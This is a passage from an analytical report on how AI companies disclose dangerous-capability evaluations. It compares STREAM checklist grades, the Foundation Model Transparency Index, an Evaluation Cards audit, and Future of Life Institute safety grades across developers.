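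Guessing explains part of the difference between the versions. On a question with five options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. A model with partial knowledge can also improve its odds on the single-answer version by ruling out some of the wrong options.

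The harder version can also magnify small differences. Suppose each question contains five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly would get the whole question right about 44% of the time, while one that judges 81% correctly would do so about 35% of the time. A four-point gap in accuracy on individual statements would become a nine-point gap in the score. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why the harder version does not simply measure the "true" difference between o3 and o1. Readers need to know which version a company used, and ideally would see results from both.

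Readers also need the number of questions to tell whether o3 had improved. If the harder version had 100 questions, and the two models' results were independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be more than 13 points, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. With 300 questions, the margin would be about 8 points, and the gap would just exceed it.

STREAM requires a company to disclose which variant it used when a test has several. This takes almost no effort, and OpenAI has since done it in the name of the test. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a later OpenAI system card, lists results for "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting". SecureBio reports that a newer pre-release model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than every other model it had tested, so o3's 44% no longer shows what the best models can do.

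#### No human comparison for Gemini

Reed and colleagues found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report lacked human baselines. Many of the worrying scenarios involve a model giving a novice abilities that normally take years of training, so readers particularly want to know how the model compares with trained people.

McCaslin and colleagues accept two kinds of reasons for a company not to run its own comparison. The comparison may be infeasible, as in their invented case of a company that would need six to twelve months to get export control approval before it could recruit participants. It may also be uninformative, for instance because earlier models already score far above human experts.

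A report can use expert judgment, rather than another model, as the reference point that replaces a human baseline. In another invented example, a company asks eight biosecurity experts to agree, over three rounds of discussion, on what different scores would mean. They decide that 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything above 65% highly concerning. A reader could then tell that the experts would find a score of 60% moderately concerning, even though nobody had given the test to people.

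Human scores for a public benchmark may already be in its designers' paper, but Google DeepMind would get no credit for those. An expert could look them up, but a reader would first have to know that they existed and check that the company had used the same version of the test. That check can go badly wrong, as the virology example shows.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of developers credited the Gemini 2.5 Pro report with quantitative results that had "AI (& human) baselines", which seems to contradict Reed and colleagues. The institute summarised the ChemBio section as a whole, so it may have counted a human comparison that applied to only part of the testing, whereas STREAM graders look at each test in turn. The two groups may also have read different versions of the card, which Google revised during 2025. Their overall judgements are closer, since the institute described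 the ChemBio material as highly detailed for Opus 4 and moderately detailed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matches the order of the STREAM scores.

#### A private test with 33 questions

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included results from a private test, but the company did not describe the test's contents, so outsiders cannot judge what a score means. It did disclose that the test had 33 questions, which helps readers estimate how precise a score is. Each question is worth about three percentage points, and a score near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points in either direction.

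The missing information is mainly about the questions' difficulty and relevance. A low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability if the questions were easy, but shows little if they were hard. The reverse is true of a high score. The questions might also test general laboratory knowledge, or a step that would hold up someone trying to make a weapon. A single example question would help show which kind were used.

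The same omission matters more for a private test than for a public one, because the model report may be the only source on a private test. Readers can look up the questions or design of a published benchmark, with some effort and some risk of error. STREAM reflects this difference in its criterion on answer keys. For an unmodified public benchmark, a company meets the minimum by naming the benchmark and its designers' institution. For any other test, it has to describe the qualifications and affiliation of the people who wrote the answers.

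### What none of the reports contained

Reed and colleagues discuss three kinds of information that none of the reports adequately supplied: example questions, detailed descriptions of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. They suggest that the companies may not have thought to include these items, because STREAM had not yet been published, or that practical constraints, different for each item, may have discouraged them from doing so.

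#### Example questions

A company might withhold example questions for security reasons. The paper argues that the company could instead redact the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of whether models help people plan biological attacks. That precedent weakens the security explanation, at least in OpenAI's case.

McCaslin and colleagues use an invented question to show that a redacted example can leave out dangerous details and still give readers a fair idea of what a test demands. The question asks for a protocol to enhance an unnamed trait of an unnamed pathogen through genetic modification. The answer must include genetic targets, step-by-step procedures, safety measures and a way to check the result. According to the accompanying note, the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and requires a typical level of detail.

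Companies may also withhold example questions to avoid contamination. A published question may end up in the training data of later models, which could then answer it from memory. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question carries much less of this risk than publishing a whole benchmark. On Anthropic's test of 33 questions, memorising one answer could raise a later model's score by three points at most, and the company could stop counting that question. If an outside organisation owns a private test, a company may need permission to print an example, but the company could say so in its report.

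#### Elicitation

Many reports give some basic information about elicitation, but a reader usually needs more detail to judge whether the testers got close to the model's best performance. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 report describes evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities".

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of the level of detail they want. The company allows the model 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per response, twice the limit for ordinary users, and up to 120 seconds to answer instead of 30. It generates five responses to each question and keeps the best. Six researchers spend eight weeks on the elicitation, first trying their methods on a sample of questions to look for faults in the set-up. These details show readers that the model had more time and more attempts than it would in normal use.

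Companies may fear that such details would help attackers, or may not want to give competitors methods that cost money to develop. Reed and colleagues consider both concerns legitimate and recommend that a company publish what it can and obtain an outside attestation for the rest.

Security and commercial concerns can explain why a company would leave some details out of its account of elicitation. A custom set of tools or a fine-tuning dataset could have commercial value, and a successful method for bypassing safeguards could help an attacker. But these concerns are a poor explanation for omitting a time limit or the number of attempts per question, because it is hard to see what a competitor or an attacker would gain from either figure.

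#### Results that would have changed the conclusion

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and decided that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. An outsider will want to know what results would have led the group to decide otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues call such results falsification conditions, after the idea that a scientific claim should specify what evidence would show it to be wrong.

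In their example, a company sends the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions before testing, and promises to raise the risk level if at least three are met. The conditions include the model beating the average human expert on two or more ChemBio benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Others concern how often testers get past the safeguards and what a panel of experts thinks. Anyone with the list can then count how many conditions the results meet.

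OpenAI and Anthropic already had parts of such a system. OpenAI's safety framework includes "indicative thresholds", which signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level, but Reed and colleagues thought the company should publish more about them. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but readers could not tell how the results would combine. For example, they would not know what Anthropic would conclude if a model passed the threshold on three tests and missed it on four.

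This omission, unlike the other two, probably has little to do with secrecy. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and accept that this can be justified while the science of evaluation is young. Companies can't easily say in advance how they will react to a mixture of results nobody has seen before. The paper proposes that they register a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, without promising to follow it mechanically. A company could revise its interpretation later, as long as readers could see that it had.

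A less flattering possibility is that companies may leave out these conditions because writing them down makes it easier to accuse a company of changing its standards later, particularly if meeting them would delay a valuable product. Reed and colleagues do not press this point, and they offer their own explanations only as possibilities. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. If companies had not thought of these items, publishing a checklist should lead them to add at least the easy ones. If the real obstacle is security or commercial value, they would be more likely to keep the details private and use outside attestation. It would be harder to excuse companies that continued to do neither.

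### How far the results reach

The three people who wrote the comparison also helped write STREAM. They know what each criterion means, which should reduce mistakes, but they also have an interest in showing that the checklist is useful. Someone else might interpret the rules differently or reject some of the criteria. McCaslin and colleagues had five people try a near-final version on two reports to see whether the wording was clear, then revised it. That is a reasonable way to develop a checklist, but it did not independently repeat the October grading. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades even if they used the same rules.

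The sample is small and deliberately favourable. Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, or even the three companies. All three companies reported a good deal, whereas the Future of Life Institute's July comparison listed no ChemBio evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. Google DeepMind's score of 5 out of 19 is therefore the lowest of the three, but it does not show that Google DeepMind is the least open company in the industry.

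The scores also cover only part of the evidence in the reports. The institute lists ten ChemBio evaluations for Opus 4. One was a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and in two others experts probed the model. These three are not benchmarks, so the first version of STREAM does not cover them properly. Anthropic devoted 16 pages of its system card to the ten evaluations, and those pages could contain both strong evidence about risk and gaps that the STREAM scores do not reflect.

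All three reports predate STREAM, so their scores measure how complete some of the best reports were before the standard came out and provide a baseline for measuring later changes. The scores are not evidence that companies ignored STREAM or were influenced by it.

Reed and colleagues' overall impression is that model reports have become more detailed over time. They are well placed to judge this, but they did not grade any earlier reports to check. They recommend that others repeat the exercise on newer models, using STREAM or something similar.

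### Later scoring with checklists

No later study appears to have graded newer model reports against STREAM. The nearest follow-up, *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), presents a broader scoring system for model documentation. The system has eight sections with 23 subsections, which cover topics ranging from a model's release date to child safety. It draws on the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act and on Stanford's transparency index.

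Unlike STREAM, the Atlas gives some items much more weight than others. Safety evaluation accounts for 25% of the total score, critical risk for 20% and data about the model for 15%, while details of implementation and sustainability together account for only 5%. This is meant to expose gaps in safety information that an unweighted total might hide, and it is a sensible answer to the problem with STREAM's equal weights. The weights are still a judgement: safety mitigations get only 4%, and someone mainly concerned with misuse might well want them to count for more.

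Because of its broader scope, the Atlas gives little weight to the details that Reed and colleagues examined. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together make up 5% of the score. A company could raise its total considerably by documenting other subjects, while its account of a virology test remained just as hard to interpret. An Atlas score can show how widely a company documents its models, but a higher score would not show that it had filled the gaps found in the spring 2025 reports.

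## Counts of disclosed items across companies and models

The Atlas is one of several projects that measure disclosure by counting. Researchers list the items a developer could disclose, check which ones it did disclose, and count them. This takes much less time per company than Reed and colleagues' close reading, so a count can cover a dozen companies or several thousand models. But the total gives little information about how well a company described any one test.

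### How a count works

The longest-running count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The index scores each company on 100 questions, with one mark for each adequate answer and zero if the company has disclosed no answer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, begins with how the company acquires its training data. It awards the mark and quotes a passage of the Claude 4 system card that mentions public web pages, paid contractors and users who opted in.

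For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two team members scored each question for each of 13 companies, making 1,300 decisions in all. They agreed 89.4% of the time, slightly more than the 85% in each earlier edition, and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. The scores are therefore fairly reliable, in the sense that two people reading the same material usually agree.

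A total can still hide what a company left out, as an invented example with eight items shows.

| Item | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of training data | 1 | 0 |
| Energy used in training | 1 | 0 |
| Pay of data workers | 1 | 0 |
| Terms of use | 1 | 1 |
| Results of general capability tests | 1 | 1 |
| Results of dangerous capability tests | 0 | 1 |
| Names of outside testers | 0 | 1 |
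| Prompts used in the tests | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Company A and Company B each disclose five of the eight items, but only Company B reports anything about whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

Looking only at the relevant rows helps, but companies can still earn the same mark for very different amounts of detail. Suppose Company A adds one sentence the following year saying that its model scored 40% on a biology test. It then gets the same mark for dangerous capability results as Company B, which wrote ten pages on the questions, the graders and the human baseline. STREAM breaks that row into more than twenty criteria.

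### Three editions of the index

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team searched published material, and companies could contest their scores | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | All 14 companies filed their own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports, and the team wrote the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

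*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition but gathered information differently, which complicates the comparison between the two scores, 37 and 58. In 2023 a company got credit only for what the team could find. In 2024 the team asked companies to answer each question in a report, which they could also use to publish information for the first time. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 items. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures made up about half of the marks.

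Those 16.6 items were real disclosures, and every company that took part in both editions made some, but most had little to do with evaluations. Wan and colleagues say that the new information clustered in three areas: human labour in the making of training data, the computing power used for training, and the enforcement of usage policies. On human labour, several companies only clarified that they had used none. The 2024 increase is therefore weak evidence that companies improved their reporting of safety tests.

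#### The fall in 2025

The average then dropped by 17 points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists this drop as its first finding, under the heading that companies "score worse this year". Three things changed at once, and each affected the average.

The set of companies changed between editions. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, which is only a third of the headline drop. Most of the rest comes from turnover, because the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged more than 60. Among the nine that stayed, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost between two and six.

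The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral had filed before but did not file again, although Anthropic commented at length on the report that the team wrote for it. Reports written by the team scored about half as high as those written by companies. Some of that gap exists because secretive companies are also less likely to file, but some of it must come from information that outsiders could not find. The team used an AI agent to check its own searches for the six companies that did not file, and the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 questions per company.

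The third change, to the questions themselves, makes the fall in scores hard to interpret, because a company that published exactly as much in 2025 as in 2024 could have scored higher or lower. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several of them stricter. A company could previously get a mark for any clear description of what its model could do, even just "text generation", but now it must say which capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made marks easier to get. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources, and it can earn a mark by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

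Wan and colleagues did find that some disclosures had been lost when they compared answers to the unchanged questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Meta used to say how many chips it had trained on, but later gave only their type and the total hours. None of the examples in that comparison concerns tests of capabilities or risks. The title of the index team's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, describes Meta and Mistral fairly well, but it goes beyond the evidence as a claim about how companies report evaluations.

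No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, although the team wrote in 2025 that it expected to publish one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the 2025 edition in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so a citation dated 2026 refers to the 2025 scores.

### The index's marks on evaluations

Fourteen of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition deal with capabilities, risks and mitigations (the measures a company takes to reduce the risks). The four on capabilities ask:

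- which abilities the company trained for
- whether it tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results at release
- whether it published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests
- how far the test questions overlap with the training data

Three of the five questions on risks cover the list of risks the company considered, test results at release, and code and prompts. The other two are about outside evaluators. The five questions on mitigations cover what the company did, which risk each measure addresses, whether the measures work, whether others could repeat that check, and how the company guards the model's weights against theft.

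The paper gives percentages for each group of questions, which convert back into marks. The last column adds them up.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | All three (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
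| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 (for comparison) | 95 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |

The problem in the invented example also occurs with Google and OpenAI. Google has the higher total, but OpenAI has twice as many marks on the questions about evaluations. Google scored more on other items, such as training data and access for researchers. For these two companies and Anthropic, the last column agrees with the STREAM scores, where Google's report is also well behind the other two. The two projects scored largely the same models, and Bommasani worked on both, so the agreement is reassuring but hardly independent.

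All nine companies at the top of the table got the mark for publishing capability results at release. Only four of the 13 companies in the index got the equivalent mark for risks, including just two that train frontier models, Anthropic and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could feature in a lawsuit.

The question requires results "concurrent with release", and Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. Google may therefore have lost the mark for publishing late rather than for not publishing, and the table does not distinguish between the two. This would also help to explain the odd tie between Google and DeepSeek, since the Future of Life Institute had found no ChemBio evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek matched Google's score by earning marks for listing the capabilities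 it had trained for, the risks it had considered and the measures it had taken.

Anthropic and OpenAI received the same eight marks. Both received the mark for naming the parties they had hired to assess risks, but neither received the one for naming the outside bodies that tested the model before release. By elimination, only IBM and Writer received that mark. The one-line versions of the two questions are very similar, so the different results probably come from the longer notes that the scorers follow.

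IBM earned 12 of the 14 marks, and no company earned the other two (overlap with training data, and repeatable checks of mitigations). Wan and colleagues quote seven risk scores from IBM's report, for categories such as violence, deception and substance abuse, but none is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Those scores are also for Granite 3.0, while the index scored Granite 3.3. Granite is a small model and may not need the tests that a frontier model does, but IBM's total does not mean that it reports dangerous capability evaluations better than Anthropic.

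The low scores for xAI, Alibaba and Mistral are based on reports that the index team wrote. This probably distorts the evaluation marks less than the others, because companies that disclose test results usually do so in public documents. For 59% of the questions about data and computing, only companies that wrote their own reports earned marks. The figure was 17% for questions about the model itself, which include all 14 in the table.

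### Missing test settings in the Evaluation Cards audit

The index scores one model from each company. Reuel and colleagues used the Evaluation Cards system, which gathers published results automatically, to examine 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in June 2026. They collected 101,843 results according to the paper's abstract, or 101,955 according to its main text. Software then checked whether each result came with the settings needed to rerun the test.

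For most tests, the required list has only two items: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also includes the evaluation's plan and its limits. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 results lacked at least one item, counting each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one result. No result for an agent test included the plan or the limits.

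Reuel and colleagues' live site has grown a good deal since then. The figures below come from a copy of the site from 11 November 2026.

| | Paper, June 2026 | Live site, 11 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| At least one setting missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Answer length missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Temperature missing (the site calls its item "decoding") | 93.9% | 76% |

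This is not good evidence of rapid improvement. If the older results and the rules stayed the same, about a third of the roughly 84,000 new combinations had complete settings, and a few large, well-documented collections could account for that. The rules may also have changed, since the site's labels for the settings differ from the paper's. Outside parties supplied 92% of the combinations on the site, so the overall percentage is very weak evidence of how developers report their evaluations.

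The most relevant figure for developers comes from a much smaller comparison of 180 cases in which both the developer and someone else had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained 0.0% of the required settings on average, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

A figure of exactly zero is somewhat suspect, because Reed and colleagues found that many model reports give at least basic information about elicitation. A company may state the answer length in the text of a system card, while the database records only the score from a table. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their source, a growing community collection, probably differs systematically from the results it leaves out. The gap between developers and outsiders may well be real, since outsiders often use standard testing software that records its settings, but its size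 is much less certain.

The paper's main findings do not separate frontier developers from the rest. It does examine one frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5, and 202 of the model's 213 results (95%) lacked a setting, almost the same share as in the whole collection. OpenAI supplied only 27 of the results, so the figure mostly reflects how others report. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures ran from 84.7% to 98.9%. Without the settings, a reader can't tell which figure to believe, or whether the organisations measured the same thing.

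Disagreements of this sort are hard to spot because few results have a second source. In the June collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

The audit checks how fully each benchmark is documented, against a list of 28 fields, and the median is 10.7%. The median is this low mainly because the project's own cataloguing is incomplete. Its system had a detailed description on file for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median falls among the two-thirds without one. For GPT-5, the documentation score was 93% for benchmarks with such a description and 11% for the others.

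The collection probably also contains few of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, which are unlikely to cover a company's private virology test, for example.

### Reporting on social impacts

The EvalEval coalition, the research network behind Evaluation Cards, has also studied how developers report their models' wider effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

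This study improves on a yes-or-no mark by giving each report zero to three points on each topic. One point means a vague mention, two means a result with little about the method, and three means enough detail for a reader to understand the result. A company that adds one sentence about a biology test would no longer tie with one that writes ten pages. Like STREAM, though, the scale does not measure the quality of the test.

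Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Some of that difference comes from the method. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was included because it covers bias. They included a developer's report because a model was released, and gave it a zero for every topic it didn't cover. The comparison shows that readers who want detail on bias should look to outside evaluations, but not that outside evaluators are three times as diligent.

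The paper gives its scores for release reports by quarter. Combined into years, they look like this:

| Year of release | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Environmental costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The decline in environmental reporting is steep and clear, but the decline in reporting on bias is less certain. The average for bias jumped to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, though it covered only 11 models. These averages also depend on which developers released models in each period. Comparing a company with its own past is more convincing. Reuel and colleagues find that Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and they see similar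 trends at Google and Anthropic.

Across all their models, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. (The paper's main table does not include xAI.) This order is nearly the reverse of the index's marks on evaluations, where Anthropic and OpenAI led and Meta was near the bottom. Meta's older models and its score of 2.75 on environmental reporting raised its average considerably. A company can disclose a lot on one subject and almost nothing on another, so there is good reason to distrust any single figure for "transparency".

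The study does not directly cover dangerous capability evaluations. It excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because those deal with topics such as biosecurity. Developers may have moved effort from bias to catastrophic risks over the same years, in which case reporting on bias could have declined while reporting on catastrophic risks improved.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers in September 2025. Their accounts suggest that some of the decline was deliberate. One interviewee at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies leave it out because they don't want to look bad.

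## Grades and critiques by expert reviewers

Expert reviewers can judge how good a disclosure is, whereas a count mostly shows that it exists. The broadest set of expert grades is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. These grades cover many companies but are hard to trace back to the evidence. Individual researchers have focused more narrowly on whether a company's published test results support the conclusion it draws from them. They examine the company's argument closely, but have done so for only a few reports.

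### How the index reaches a grade

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute still listed it as current on its home page in early December.

The institute's staff first collect facts about nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They use model reports, research papers, news articles and a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey in 2026. Staff arrange the facts in "grading sheets", with a column for each company, and send the sheets to a panel of seven outside experts.

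Each reviewer grades whole domains rather than single indicators, and only the domains in their own field. The sheets describe an absolute standard for each grade, but each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letter grades into numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the six domains to get an overall score.

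The domain closest to evaluation reporting is Risk Assessment, which has six indicators:

- whether the company tested for dangerous capabilities
- how clearly it explained its elicitation
- whether it ran human uplift trials
- whether independent experts reviewed its evaluations
- whether outsiders tested the model before release
- whether it rewards people who report safety flaws (a "bug bounty")

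Only the indicator on elicitation is mainly about disclosure. The others are about what a company did, which reviewers usually know only because the company disclosed it. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### The Risk Assessment grades

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used the same six indicators and drew on evidence up to 8 November 2025. Unlike the 2026 edition, it gave a numerical score for each domain.

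| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Model graded in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ | GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ | Muse Spark |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- | Grok 4.1 |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F | GLM 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F | Qwen 3.5 Max |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F | V4 |
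| Mistral | Not graded | F | Mistral Large 3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell, but this is weak evidence that their reporting got worse. Two members of the 2025 panel left and one new member joined, and the institute does not say which reviewers graded which domain. In 2025 it required at least three grades per domain. With only three, one reviewer giving a C instead of a B lowers the average by a third of a point, about one step on the scale. Reviewers also had much the same main complaints about the leading companies in both editions, a lack of uplift trials and of independent review.

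Z.ai's fall is easier to explain. In 2025 the reviewers praised it for having outside evaluators test its model before widespread internal use and for letting them publish their results without censorship. In 2026 Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5 before release.

Meta's D+ is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The institute's sheets cite about 55 pages of Meta's Muse Spark safety report on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but fewer than 20 pages of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The panel criticised Meta for omitting tests of manipulation, but the sheet records none for GPT-5.5 either. Page counts are a weak measure of quality, and the reviewers may have had good reasons for placing Meta more than half a grade point below OpenAI. However, their published comments do not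 explain the gap.

The institute based xAI's grade on Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, two months before the evidence cutoff. The reviewers' complaint about "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on AI research and development, therefore applies to the earlier model.

### What the companies disclosed about elicitation

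Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports from spring 2025 described elicitation in enough detail. The institute's elicitation sheet lists the techniques that companies disclosed for their 2026 models. Many of the tests on the sheet are hacking challenges, including a set called Cybench. "Refusals removed" means the company also tested a version of the model without some or all of the training that makes it decline dangerous requests.

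| Company | Extra computing or attempts | Tools | Refusals removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Longer reasoning in most weapons tests; 10 trials per Cybench challenge | Biology software, search, a simulated browser process | Weapons and AI research tests |
| OpenAI | 12 attempts per hacking challenge; 4 on a protein design task | Computers with hacking software; web browser | Versions with fewer refusals, for outside testers |
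| Google DeepMind | "Deep Think" mode in all risk areas | Command line, scripts and a planning routine | None listed |
| Meta | 1 to 30 attempts per Cybench challenge, with up to 100 answers submitted | Command line, biology software, specialised chips | Weapons and social engineering tests |
| xAI | None listed | None listed | Dual-use capability tests |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None listed | None listed | None listed |

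A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a challenge on 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 10% chance of success with one attempt, a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. The higher figures may be more relevant, because an attacker who can check whether a hack worked can keep trying.

Even the institute's own staff seem to have been confused about how many attempts Anthropic's Cybench measure allows. They describe it in one place as success within ten attempts, and elsewhere as the success rate for a single attempt, measured over ten trials, with a result of 96%. The second description is probably right, since it appears twice, but the two would mean quite different things for a weaker model.

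A list of techniques reveals little about their effect, as Google's entry shows. The institute credits Google with using Deep Think, which gives the model more computing time, in all risk areas. But Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think on the cyberattack tests, and disclosed that the model did significantly worse with it. For further details of its methods, Google's card refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, and the entries on tools come from that report.

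On this evidence, the leading companies all disclose something about elicitation, and Meta's entry is as specific as any. The sheet does not show how many of these descriptions are detailed enough to meet STREAM's criteria.

### Three gaps that reviewers found almost everywhere

#### No uplift trials on the flagship models

No company reported a human uplift trial on the model the institute graded, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Some companies had run or taken part in such trials with earlier models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. In one, experts with doctorates tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a dangerous virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 card.

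The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Novices did physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, with or without help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google used preliminary results from the trial in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

Laboratory trials take time, while companies now release models every few months, so a rule that counts only trials on the newest model will often give a score of zero. A trial on an earlier model is still useful, but it probably understates what a more capable successor could do. A company that relies on an old trial therefore needs to explain why the result still applies.

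#### Little independent review

The sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under independent review of safety evaluations. This indicator covers outside checks of whether a company reported its own tests accurately, whether the tests were good, and whether the company interpreted the results sensibly. It is separate from outside testing, in which another organisation runs its own tests on the model. METR's reviews of unpublished company material are closer to what the indicator describes.

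Outside testing was much more common. OpenAI named Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government institutes among its testers for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also used outside testers. But the companies control much of what readers learn from these tests. OpenAI decides what its system card includes from an outside test, and testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. Google writes its own summary of the findings and decides the final wording.

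Both companies offer to pay their testers and say that payment does not depend on the findings. The sheet lists no financial ties between OpenAI and either METR or the two government institutes. Payment is a weaker reason for distrust than company control over publication, because a paid tester who can publish freely can still contradict the company in public.

Much of this detail seems to come from the companies' answers to the survey rather than from their model reports. For example, OpenAI and Google both said that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. A company can therefore improve its grade by answering the institute's questions without changing its model report, whereas STREAM gives no credit for such answers.

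#### Thin coverage of internal use

The reviewers also found that companies said little about the risks of using a model internally before its release. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had used it broadly for a period. If the model had posed a risk to OpenAI's own systems or research, the outside tests would have come too late to prevent it.

In its published summary, the institute writes that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. But the institute's own grading sheet records Meta's disclosure that it completed outside tests of Muse Spark before broad internal use, which is the better practice.

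The index is also poorly designed to assess internal use of models. Its indicator on dangerous capability tests deliberately focuses on models released to outsiders because companies disclose so little about internal ones. The criticism still seems fair, but it comes mostly from the reviewers' comments and a single line about the timing of outside tests.

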